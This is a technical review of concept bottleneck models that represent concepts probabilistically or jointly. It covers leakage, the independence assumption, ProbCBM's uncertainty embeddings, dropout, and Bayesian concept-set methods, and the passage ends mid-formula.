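# Probabilistic, stochastic and energy-based concept bottleneck models

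## What a concept bottleneck predicts, and what a single score leaves out

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. Its concept predictor takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and scores each property on a list that people drew up beforehand: yellow breast, black bill, striped wing. Its label predictor then uses only those scores to predict the label, here the species. A user can read the scores to see what the label is based on, and can correct a wrong score, after which the model recomputes the label. Systems for recognising faces and animals already worked this way in 2009, but neural networks that go straight from pixels to label soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and closed most of that gap in accuracy.

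The standard CBM gives each concept a single score and predicts each concept separately. A reader can't tell from a score of 0.5 for "yellow belly" whether the belly is out of frame or the training data had no birds of that kind, and correcting "yellow breast" does not change the score for "yellow belly". Since 2022 several research groups have built CBMs that replace the single score with a probability distribution, model the concepts jointly, or do both.

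### From a photograph to a species

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where x is the input, g the concept predictor and f the label predictor. To build it, they take an ordinary image network, resize one layer to have one neuron per concept, and add a training loss that pushes each neuron towards the human annotation for its concept. Their bird model predicts 112 concepts and 200 species. The concept predictor is a large image network and the label predictor is a single linear layer.

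*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) uses a photograph of a yellow warbler as its running example. The concept predictor turns the photograph into 112 real numbers, called logits. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), converts a logit ℓ into a probability. With an invented logit of −1.4, "primary colour: yellow" gets a probability of about 0.2. For each species, the label predictor multiplies every logit by a weight and adds up the results, and a softmax function turns the 200 sums into probabilities. Because the logit for yellow is too low, another species may get the highest probability.

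The user sees that the bird is yellow and intervenes, which means setting the predicted concept to its correct value at test time. This label predictor takes logits as input, and the sigmoid reaches 1 only at infinity, so she cannot enter a 1. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. If the 95th percentile is 3.0, the logit rises by 4.4, from −1.4 to 3.0. If the yellow warbler has a weight of 0.5 on this concept, its weighted sum rises by 2.2, and its odds against any species with zero weight on the concept are multiplied by about nine (e^2.2). The other 111 logits do not change.

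Koh and colleagues simulated the user's corrections with the dataset's labels. They corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour sets "red wing", "black wing" and the rest. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-level scale. Correcting a concept changes a value inside the model and does not imply that the concept causes the outcome in the world. In their example, swelling does not cause arthritis, but replacing a wrong value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade.

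Vandenhirtz and colleagues question why correcting one concept should leave the others unchanged. If the user confirms that a bird's primary colour is yellow, a yellow crown becomes more likely, but the standard CBM does not update its crown prediction.

### Soft and hard bottlenecks, and leakage

A bottleneck is soft if the label predictor receives concept probabilities or logits, and hard if it receives only 0/1 values. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

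- Independent training fits the concept predictor and the label predictor separately, both to the annotated concepts, so the label predictor works from predicted scores only at test time.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first and then fits the label predictor to its outputs.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ > 0 sets how much the concepts count.

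The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the bird test images, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for a comparable network trained without concepts. Interventions, in which a user supplies true concept values, reversed the ranking. They helped the independent model most, plausibly because its label predictor had also trained on true values.

Some of the accuracy of soft bottlenecks comes from leakage, which is label information that the concept representations carry beyond the values of the concepts themselves. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates this with an animal classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values cannot separate them. But joint training can produce a concept predictor that scores fur slightly above tail for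 cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs, and the label predictor can then separate them by comparing the two scores. A user sees two correct concepts and a correct label, but the concepts do not explain the label. If she confirms "fur" by setting it to 1, she removes the hidden signal and the prediction may get worse.

Papers disagree about how well the training scheme protects against leakage. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training as a compromise because the concept predictor trains without reference to the label. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues measured leakage after sequential training too, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). A soft score varies with the input's distance from the concept's decision boundary, so it carries information about where the input lies as well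 as whether the concept holds. They found that even hard concepts can leak some of this information.

The concept embedding model (CEM), a frequent baseline that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, is designed to give the label predictor more information about each concept than a single score. It represents concept k by the vector p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻, where v⁺ and v⁻ are embeddings for "present" and "absent" and p is the concept's probability, and passes the whole vector to the label predictor.

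A hard CBM goes the other way, and its label then has a clear probabilistic meaning:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every combination c of concept values. With 112 concepts there are about 5 × 10³³ combinations, so in practice the model samples some of them and averages the label predictor's output. Hard CBMs tend to be less accurate than soft ones. Havasi and colleagues say this is because the concept list may lack information needed to predict the label, and because the usual concept predictor cannot represent dependencies between concepts.

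### The independence assumption

The usual concept predictor computes the probability of a whole combination of K concepts as a product:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x)$$

This assumes conditional independence, meaning that given the input, knowing one concept gives no information about another. Yellow breasts and yellow bellies can still go together across a collection of photographs, because both scores rise on yellow birds. If every score is exactly 0 or 1, the product represents the joint distribution exactly, since a single certain combination always factorises. When scores lie in between, the product can lose information about how the concepts depend on each other.

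Havasi and colleagues use "fur" and "scales" as an example of concepts that exclude each other. Suppose a model assigns each one probability 0.5 on a blurred photograph. The product rule then gives each of the four combinations probability 0.25. But if the concepts exclude each other, "both" has probability 0, and so does "neither", since 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

| Combination | Product of the two scores | Concepts that exclude each other |
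|---|---|---|
| Fur and scales | 25% | 0% |
| Fur only | 25% | 50% |
| Scales only | 25% | 50% |
| Neither | 25% | 0% |

Both columns give fur and scales a probability of 50% each, so checking one concept at a time cannot distinguish the columns. The difference matters when the model uses the concepts together. A hard CBM that samples from the product column gives its label predictor an impossible animal half the time, and the label predictor's training on real animals included no such examples. A soft CBM can avoid this problem because its label predictor receives the pair (0.5, 0.5) and can learn what that pair usually means.

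The product rule also gives the wrong answer after an intervention. Once a user confirms fur, the probability of scales should fall from 0.5 to 0, but the product rule leaves it at 0.5. The error shrinks as the scores approach 0 or 1. With scores of 0.99 for fur and 0.01 for scales, the product rule puts only about 1% on "both" and 1% on "neither". Modelling concept dependence, meaning any departure from conditional independence, should therefore help most on ambiguous inputs and early in a series of corrections.

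### What a score of 0.5 hides

Even for a single concept, the score gives a probability but not the reason the model is unsure. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) begin *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* with photographs of one bird species in which the tail or belly is missing from the picture, or the light changes the colours. They argue that training makes the problem worse because annotators usually label concepts per class to save work, so a photograph without a visible tail still carries the species' tail label. The random cropping used to enlarge a training set also cuts off more parts.

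This kind of uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, is called aleatoric. More training photographs would not show a belly that is out of frame, though a second picture of the same bird might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, for example when the training set had few birds of that kind, and more training data would reduce it. The distinction matters because a user can resolve a doubtful concept in some cases by looking more closely, but in others should distrust the model altogether.

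A little arithmetic separates the two. Let p be the probability that the concept is present, and suppose that instead of one value for p there is a distribution over values, with mean p̄, because many versions of the network fit the training data about equally well. The total variance of the 0/1 concept then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The term E[p(1 − p)] is the aleatoric uncertainty and Var(p) is the epistemic uncertainty. If every version of the network outputs 0.5 for the missing belly, the aleatoric term is 0.25 and the epistemic term is 0. If half of them output 0 and half output 1 for an unfamiliar bird, the terms are 0 and 0.25. A standard CBM shows only the mean score, which is 0.5 in both cases.

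An uncertainty computed from the score alone adds no information to it. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, computes the uncertainty of a point score c as c(1 − c), the left-hand side of the equation above. Kim and colleagues instead have their network predict a separate spread for each concept, which can differ between two inputs with the same score.

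### Datasets and accuracy measures

Most of the evidence on these models comes from four image collections.

- CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers without birding expertise marked 312 attributes, and their answers were noisy. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority answer and kept the attributes that then held for at least ten species, which left 112. The labels therefore describe the species and not always the photograph, which complicates any judgement of calibration or faithfulness.
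- AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) holds 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, again with one fixed profile per class.
- CelebA holds about 200,000 images of faces with 40 attributes. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, follow earlier work in using the eight most balanced attributes as concepts, with 256 classes.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small images in ten classes and has no human concept labels. Vandenhirtz and colleagues took 143 concepts that the language model GPT-3 had generated for an earlier project and labelled them with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. They compared each image's match to the concept with its match to the concept's negation. A high concept accuracy here means agreement with CLIP.

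The full concept lists in CUB and AwA2 determine the class, so *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cuts the lists to 22 concepts for CUB and 9 for AwA2 to test models on incomplete lists.

Concept accuracy is the share of single concept predictions that are right. Overall concept accuracy is the share of inputs for which every concept is right. For N inputs and K concepts, Xu and colleagues define them as

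$$C_{acc} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat c_k^{(j)} = c_k^{(j)}\big), \qquad C_{overall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat c^{(j)} = c^{(j)}\big)$$

where the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Label accuracy is the share of inputs with the right label. An intervention curve plots any of these against the number of concepts that a user has corrected.

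Concept accuracy and overall concept accuracy can differ widely. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, a plain CBM on CUB reaches 96.4% concept accuracy but 36.4% overall concept accuracy, which counts an image only if every concept is right. The 96.4% overstates how well the model predicts concepts, since only about one CUB concept in ten is present on average and a predictor that always answered "absent" would score around 90%. The 36.4% is much higher than independent errors would produce. If each of the 112 predictions had a 3.6% chance of being wrong, regardless of the other predictions and of the image, all of them would be right on only 1.6% of images. The errors are evidently concentrated in some of the images, with an average of about six wrong concepts on each image that has any.

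Xu and colleagues treat overall concept accuracy as a sign that a model captures correlations between concepts. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because errors also cluster when some photographs are harder than others, even in a model that assumes the concepts are conditionally independent.

Absolute figures are safe to compare only within a single paper. CEM reaches 69.6% label accuracy on CUB in tests by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, who use a small image network and leave out the part of CEM's training that prepares it for interventions. It reaches 79.6% in tests by Xu and colleagues, who use a much larger network.

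### The model families

The families differ in where they put the randomness, which determines the dependencies they can express. Kim and colleagues' probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) gives each concept its own random embedding, so it represents uncertainty about single concepts but still assumes that concepts are independent. The autoregressive predictor of Havasi and colleagues, the stochastic CBM (SCBM) of Vandenhirtz and colleagues and the energy-based CBM (ECBM) of Xu and colleagues all drop that assumption. Bayesian methods put a distribution over the network's parameters and can in principle be combined with any of these designs. Some newer work models both uncertainty and dependence. *ReCBM* (2026), for example, uses each concept's uncertainty to control which concepts may pass evidence to others and which should receive a correction from them.

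| Family | What is random | Dependencies it can express, given the input | How it computes a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft CBM | Only the 0/1 outcome behind each score | None | One pass of the label predictor over logits or probabilities |
| Hard CBM | The 0/1 value of each concept | None | Average of the label predictor over sampled 0/1 combinations |
| CEM | Only the 0/1 outcome behind each score | None | One pass over the mixed concept embeddings |
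| ProbCBM | An embedding vector per concept, with a normal distribution | None between concepts | Average over sampled embeddings, or one pass over their means |
| Autoregressive CBM | The 0/1 values, sampled one after another | In principle any, since each concept takes all earlier ones as input | Average over sampled 0/1 combinations |
| SCBM | All logits together, with a joint normal distribution, then the 0/1 values | Linear dependence between logits | Average over sampled 0/1 combinations |
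| ECBM | Concepts and label together, with lower energy for combinations that fit better | Nonlinear interactions among concepts and between concepts and label | Search for the concepts and label with the lowest joint energy, which also includes a direct link from input to label |

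## Concepts as probabilistic embeddings

An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes for an input, with similar inputs getting nearby vectors. A probabilistic embedding is a probability distribution over such vectors, which should be narrow for a clear input and wide for an ambiguous one. The probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) of Kim and colleagues predicts a separate distribution for each concept. The distribution's position mostly determines the concept's probability, and its spread measures the uncertainty.

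### Regions instead of points

Probabilistic embeddings are older than CBMs. In 2014 Vilnis and McCallum represented words by normal distributions, so that a general word such as "composer" could have a wider distribution than "Bach". *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (Oh, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to images, and ProbCBM extends that method. The 2018 network outputs a mean and a set of variances for each image. To decide whether two images show the same thing, it draws eight points from each image's distribution, uses a sigmoid to turn the distance between each pair of points, one from each image, into a match probability, and averages the 64 results.

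They tested this on pictures of two or three handwritten digits side by side, with black rectangles covering some of the digits. In one test, the network had to identify clean two-digit images by comparing them with a gallery of partly covered ones. Accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary two-dimensional embeddings and 76.0% with probabilistic ones. When the gallery was also clean, accuracy rose only from 87.1% to 87.9%. The advantage also shrank with more dimensions, because every method was then nearly perfect on such simple images.

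Oh and colleagues designed the spread to measure aleatoric uncertainty. In preliminary experiments it identified covered digits well, but it worked less well on digit combinations absent from the training set. ProbCBM has the same limitation, so although a wide region suggests that the concept is ambiguous in the photograph, a narrow one does not show that the network was trained on birds of this kind.

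### From the image to concepts and a label

ProbCBM starts with an image network that all concepts share. For each concept c, a small separate module then outputs a mean vector μ_c and a vector of variances s_c, each with 16 entries. Together they define a normal distribution:

$$p(z_c \mid x) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_c,\ \mathrm{diag}(s_c)\big)$$

The covariance matrix is diagonal, so the 16 coordinates vary independently of one another. The model also learns two fixed points per concept, called anchors. The positive anchor z_c⁺ stands for "present" and the negative anchor z_c⁻ for "absent". To get a probability, the model draws N points from the distribution (N = 50 in the experiments), checks for each point which anchor is nearer and by how much, and averages:

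$$p(c = 1 \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sigma\Big(a\big(\lVert z_c^{(n)} - z_c^-\rVert - \lVert z_c^{(n)} - z_c^+\rVert\big)\Big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function and a > 0 is a learned scale that starts at 5. An average over random draws is called a Monte Carlo estimate.

Kim and colleagues use two anchors so that the variances measure uncertainty. A single "present" anchor would be enough to define a probability, since a point far from it could count as "absent". But training would then push the embeddings of images without the concept away from that anchor in any direction, and their variances would grow much larger than those of images with the concept, even when the picture was clear. With two anchors, training pulls these embeddings toward the "absent" anchor instead.

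For the label, the model joins one sampled point from every concept into a long vector and projects it to a class embedding h with a single linear layer. On the bird photographs of CUB, 112 concepts with 16 coordinates each give 1,792 numbers, which the layer reduces to 128. Each class k has a learned anchor g_k, and the model compares distances again:

$$h^{(n)} = W^\top\big[z_1^{(n)}, \dots, z_K^{(n)}\big] + b, \qquad p(y = k \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\exp\big(-d\,\lVert h^{(n)} - g_k\rVert\big)}{\sum_{k'} \exp\big(-d\,\lVert h^{(n)} - g_{k'}\rVert\big)}$$

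where d > 0 is another learned scale. To intervene, a user replaces the sampled points of a concept with the anchor for its true value. The model can also skip sampling and use the means μ_c. The anchors have a cost of their own, and Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, leave them out of their design because they make inference more expensive and add settings to tune.

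### Training in two stages

The first stage trains the concept predictor. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy between concept probabilities and concept labels, plus a small multiple of a second term for each concept. This term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the concept's distribution and a standard normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a diagonal covariance it has a closed form:

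$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{16}\big(s_{c,j} + \mu_{c,j}^2 - 1 - \ln s_{c,j}\big)$$

Without the KL term, training would tend to shrink the variances until every sample equals the mean, because a sampled point that strays towards the negative anchor raises the cross-entropy when the label is "present". The −ln s in the KL term penalises this shrinkage. The penalty is zero at a variance of 1 and about 1.8 per coordinate at 0.01, and each further tenfold cut adds about 1.15, so it grows without limit as the variance approaches zero.

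On three-digit images, Oh and colleagues found that the regions shrank almost to points with a KL multiplier of 10⁻⁶ and approached the standard normal distribution with 10⁻². Without the KL term, the rank correlation between uncertainty and identification errors was −0.08 on clean images and 0.18 on covered ones. With a multiplier of 10⁻⁴, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.55. ProbCBM uses a multiplier of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

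The second stage trains the label predictor on embeddings from the trained concept predictor. For each concept in each sample, the training procedure replaces the sampled point, with probability 0.5, with the anchor for the true concept value. The label predictor thus learns from both predicted and true concepts, which keeps it from relying on wrong predictions and prepares it for interventions. Kim and colleagues varied the replacement probability and saw no significant change in accuracy except at 1, where the label predictor is never trained on predicted concepts, as in the independent training of a standard CBM.

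### Same probability, different uncertainty

The uncertainty score of a concept is the geometric mean of its variances, with D the number of coordinates:

$$u_c = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{D} s_{c,j}\Big)^{1/D}$$

The product is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which grows with the volume that the distribution fills. Computing the score needs no sampling.

An invented two-dimensional example shows what the score adds. The positive anchor for "yellow belly" is at (1, 0), the negative anchor is at (−1, 0), and a = 5. Photograph A shows, in clear light, a belly whose colour is between yellow and white. In photograph B the belly is out of frame. The network gives both embeddings a mean of (0, 0), midway between the anchors, with small variances for A and large ones for B.

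| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Variances | 0.04 and 0.01 | 0.64 and 0.16 |
| Probability at a point one standard deviation to the right | 0.88, at (0.2, 0) | 0.9997, at (0.8, 0) |
| Probability at its mirror image on the left | 0.12, at (−0.2, 0) | 0.0003, at (−0.8, 0) |
| Concept probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty score | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The point (0.2, 0) is 1.2 from the negative anchor and 0.8 from the positive anchor, so its concept probability is σ(5 × (1.2 − 0.8)) = 0.88. Every point to the right of the midpoint has an equally likely mirror image on the left, and the two points' concept probabilities sum to 1. The average concept probability is therefore exactly 0.5 for both photographs, but B's score is 16 times A's.

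A single network produces all of B's samples, and their spread represents what cannot be determined from the photograph. The equation in the previous section that splits variance into an aleatoric and an epistemic part would class this uncertainty as epistemic, because the samples give probabilities near 0 and 1. But that equation averages over different networks that fit the data about equally well, not over samples from one network.

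Away from the midpoint, the spread also changes the probability. With a mean of (0.4, 0) and B's variances, the mean alone gives a probability of 0.98, while averaging over samples gives about 0.69 because nearly a third of the samples fall on the negative side. Concept accuracy counts both values as "present", so it does not capture the difference.

Uncertainty about concepts carries over to the label because the class embedding is a linear function of the concept embeddings. If Σ is the diagonal matrix of all concept variances, the class embedding has covariance W^⊤ΣW, whose determinant is the class uncertainty. For example, if the class embedding has only one coordinate, which gives weight 1 to the first coordinate of "yellow belly" and 0.5 to the second, the concept contributes a variance of 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0425 for photograph A and 0.68 for photograph B. Once a user sets the concept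 to an anchor, it contributes no variance.

### Tests on synthetic digits

Kim and colleagues first tested the model on images that they built from handwritten digits, with the ten digits as concepts. They paired the digits (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on), gave both members of a pair the same colour, and never put both in one image. Each of the twelve classes is a combination of four digits. Half of the images leave out one digit, but any three digits of a combination still identify its class. The model reached 99.8% accuracy on both concepts and classes on 11,244 test images.

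In their examples, the concept "1" had low uncertainty in an image with a 1 and in an image with a 0, since a 0 rules out a 1. Its uncertainty was high in an image with neither, although a person would say that the 1 is plainly missing. The score therefore seems to reflect how little evidence the image contains for either anchor, which can differ from how hard the question is. Covering the upper half of a digit raised the uncertainty of that digit's concept and of the class.

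### Tests on birds and animals

Kim and colleagues used CUB and AwA2 for the real photographs. They kept the 45 of AwA2's 85 attributes that are visible in a picture, dropping ones such as "fast". All models used the same small image network and the same mild cropping and colour changes in training. The table gives mean accuracies over three training runs.

| Data and image size | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
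|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 224 pixels | CBM | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| | ProbCBM | 94.9% | 68.0% |
| | ProbCBM with point embeddings | 95.0% | 67.7% |
| | ProbCBM, means instead of samples at test time | 94.9% | 67.9% |
| CUB, 299 pixels | CBM | 95.6% | 70.8% |
| | CEM | 95.4% | 75.9% |
| | ProbCBM | 95.6% | 71.8% |
| AwA2 | CBM | 97.5% | 87.7% |
| | ProbCBM | 97.5% | 88.0% |
| | ProbCBM with point embeddings | 97.5% | 88.0% |

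ProbCBM predicts labels slightly better than the standard CBM, but the version with point embeddings does almost as well. Most of the small gain therefore comes from giving each concept a vector, and very little comes from the randomness. CEM is four points more accurate than ProbCBM on CUB. It trains the concept and label predictors jointly, so its concept vectors can encode any information that helps predict the label, and it has 15.6 million parameters compared with ProbCBM's 12.5 million. The probabilistic version is therefore worth using only if its uncertainty estimates are good.

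To test the uncertainty estimates, Kim and colleagues covered a 64 × 64 pixel square in the centre of each 299-pixel CUB image, about 5% of its area, and counted the images whose uncertainty rose. They compared ProbCBM with a CBM, a CEM and a CBM with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output varies. Uncertainty rose in a larger share of images for ProbCBM than for any of the others, and the CBM with dropout did better than the plain CBM.

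However, the comparison used different measures of uncertainty, the volume for ProbCBM and the entropy of the predicted probabilities for the other models. Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls whenever the covered patch moves a doubtful score closer to 0 or 1, so some of the gap may come from the choice of measure. The test also checks only whether uncertainty increases, not whether the increase occurs in the concepts that the patch hides.

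Larger patches and stronger hue shifts also increased uncertainty more. For the concept "buff legs", two photographs with no visible legs had wide regions between the positive and negative anchors, while photographs with buff legs lay near the positive anchor and those with red legs lay near the negative one. When Kim and colleagues sorted the test images by uncertainty into ten equal groups, the more uncertain groups had lower accuracy for both concepts and labels.

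The intervention experiment on CUB corrected concepts in 28 groups of related ones, using the dataset's labels in place of a user's corrections. One run corrected the groups in random order, and another started with the group containing the most uncertain concept. Label accuracy rose faster in the order of uncertainty. It eventually reached 100%, which is easy on CUB because concept labels are assigned per species. Once every concept has moved to its anchor, the label predictor receives one of only 200 different inputs. The experiment shows that choosing corrections by the uncertainty score works better than choosing them at random, but it did not compare the score with simpler measures such as the distance of the probability from 0.5.

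### What the volume measures

The uncertainty score is the size of a region in a learned embedding space. Training does not calibrate it to an error rate, so a score of 0.32 does not mean that the model is wrong 32% of the time. The scale also depends on the multiplier of the KL term, so scores from models trained with different multipliers are not comparable.

The volume also depends on variance in directions that do not affect the concept's probability. In the two-dimensional example, a point that moves straight up or down from the midpoint stays equally far from both anchors, so its probability remains 0.5. If a photograph C has variances 0.04 and 1, its samples' predictions about the belly vary no more than A's, but its score is √(0.04 × 1) = 0.2, ten times A's. The KL term encourages this because it pulls the variance towards 1 in any direction that does not affect the cross-entropy.

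*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* later tested ProbCBM on CUB. Concepts that ProbCBM gave a probability of 0.00 had rescaled uncertainties from 0.00 to 1.00, and the uncertainty was often low for parts of the bird that were hard to see.

The class uncertainty can also wrongly fall to zero during interventions. On CUB, the class embedding has 128 dimensions, and each uncorrected concept adds 16 independent directions of variation. With seven concepts left uncorrected, the embedding varies in at most 112 directions, so its region has zero volume and the computed class uncertainty would be zero.

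### A correction stays with its concept

ProbCBM keeps the standard CBM's conditional independence, because a separate module computes each concept's distribution and the model draws the samples independently. Correcting "yellow breast" therefore leaves the mean, variances and probability of "yellow belly" unchanged. A full covariance matrix within each concept would not change this, because the missing covariances are between concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues model covariances between concept logits, so that one correction updates all correlated concepts.

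A correction can also fail to change the label. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with computer-generated images of fictional robots. A robot's type depends on three body parts, and 87.5% of the robots are of one type. The concept detector did no better than chance on two of the three parts. Only the concept loss shapes ProbCBM's anchors, and training with that loss picked up no difference in the images between "present" and "absent" for these parts, so the two anchors for each part ended up nearly identical. Swapping one for the other then barely changed the label predictor's input.

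ProbCBM assigned every robot to the common type. Its accuracy was 87.5% before any correction and 87.2% after up to three perfect corrections, while a standard CBM rose from 83.9% to 96.6%. With all seven concepts corrected, ProbCBM reached 91.6% and the standard CBM 97.3%. The experiment used a small network and four training runs, but the same thing should happen in any ProbCBM whose anchors learn from the concept loss alone. It matters most for concepts that are hard to see in the image, which are also the ones where human correction can help most.

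### More than the concept's name

A user sees one probability and one uncertainty score per concept, while the label predictor receives 16 numbers per concept. The concept probability computed from a sampled point depends only on how much nearer the point lies to one anchor than to the other. Fixing that difference leaves 15 degrees of freedom in which the point can move without changing the probability. Its position along those 15 can encode the bird's shape or the background, and the label predictor can use that information.

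Two features of the training discourage leakage. The label loss never reaches the concept predictor, so the predictor is not trained to hide label information in the vectors, and the KL term penalizes information about the image in the vectors. But the penalty is small, and the vectors come from an image network whose features describe the whole photograph. Kim and colleagues list leakage as an unsolved problem of their model. Skirzyński and colleagues compared four architectures in a single training run on the robots and measured the highest leakage in ProbCBM. A related worry is that a concept's score may depend on parts of the image that do not show the concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that richer concept representations such as ProbCBM's reduce this dependence in some situations but do not remove it.

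## Bayesian, credal and conformal methods

ProbCBM represents the ambiguity of a photograph using one trained network and a fixed list of concepts. Other networks that fit the same data might make different predictions, another list might predict the label better, and ProbCBM's uncertainty score does not give an error rate. Three groups of methods address these gaps. Bayesian methods put a probability distribution over the network's weights, the concept list or the importance of each concept. Credal methods give each concept a range of probabilities. Conformal methods return a set of labels or concepts that contains the true one at a chosen rate.

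| Method | What is uncertain | How the method computes it | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | The network's weights | Average over random dropout masks | None in practice |
| Posterior over concept sets | Which concepts belong in the model | Random search, with a language model proposing concepts | Finds the best-predicting sets as the data grow without limit |
| Bayesian concept importance | How much each concept matters to a trained network | Linear regression with a closed-form posterior | Proofs for a simplified linear case |
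| Credal CBM | The probability of each concept | Lowest and highest output of several prediction heads | None on how often the range is right |
| Conformal sets | The label or the concept values | Threshold from labelled calibration examples | Contains the truth at the chosen rate on average, if the data are exchangeable |

### Averaging over dropout masks

Monte Carlo dropout, one of the baselines for ProbCBM, continues at prediction time the random switching-off that dropout applies during training. Each random pattern, or mask, gives a slightly different network. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that a network with dropout approximates a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model. Each mask therefore counts as one draw of the weights w from an approximate posterior q(w), the distribution over weights given the training data. With T masks, the concept probability is

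$$p(c = 1 \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sigma\big(\ell(x; w_t)\big), \qquad w_t \sim q(w)$$

where ℓ is the concept's logit.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed this average to get soft concepts without leakage. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would also stop the leakage, but it would discard the model's uncertainty, which can help predict the label. One of their artificial datasets shows why ordinary soft scores leak. Its points come from four clusters at different heights. The concept depends on whether the cluster lies above or below a line, and each concept value occurs equally often with each label. For illustration, the last column sets the logit equal to the height.

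| Height of the cluster | Concept | Label | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The true concept value contains no information about the label, but the four soft scores differ, so a flexible label predictor can recover the label from them.

Lockhart and colleagues tried two ways of averaging over masks. One averages the soft scores, as in the formula above. The other first rounds each mask's score to 0 or 1, so the average is the share of masks that output "present". Their label predictor takes the majority label of the three training examples with the most similar concept scores, so it can use almost any information in the scores. The table gives label accuracy for three of their six datasets.

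| Dataset | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Dropout, soft scores averaged | Dropout, rounded scores averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, concept unrelated to label | 49.5% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 49.7% |
| Odd or even digit, with only the concepts "3" and "4" and no 3s or 4s in the data | 50.5% | 67.3% | 64.9% | 50.2% |
| Concept ambiguous for every example of one label | 51.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 95.2% |

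In the first two rows the concepts carry no information about the label, so accuracy above 50% comes from leakage. Averaging soft scores leaks almost as much as using a single soft score, because the average still varies with the point's distance from the concept boundary. Rounding the scores before averaging reduces accuracy to chance. In the third row the predictions for ambiguous examples vary across masks, and the label predictor can use that variation.

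In this third result, the disagreement gives the label predictor more information than the true concept value does. This is leakage in the strict sense, but Lockhart and colleagues count it as a legitimate use of uncertainty. Rounding can also hide uncertainty. If every mask gives a concept a probability of 0.6, the rounded average is 1 and the concept looks certain. They tested small networks on artificial points and handwritten digits, and they do not prove that the leakage disappears in general.

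### A posterior over concept sets

Dropout leaves the concept list fixed. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, treat the list itself as unknown. Their method, BC-LLM, starts with K concepts, each a question such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?". A language model answers the question for every example, and a logistic regression predicts the label from the answers. The method then revises the list one concept at a time:

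1. It removes one concept and splits the data at random, usually into halves.
2. It summarises which short phrases in one half best predict the label beyond the remaining concepts, and the language model proposes replacements based on this summary.
3. The language model answers the proposed questions for every example.
4. The method compares how well the old and new lists predict the labels in the other half, and accepts or rejects the replacement.

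Let S be the half that the language model's proposal draws on, Sᶜ the other half, **c** the current list and **c**′ the list with the replacement. The basic version accepts the replacement with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y_{S^c} \mid y_S, \mathbf{c}', X)}{p(y_{S^c} \mid y_S, \mathbf{c}, X)}\right\}$$

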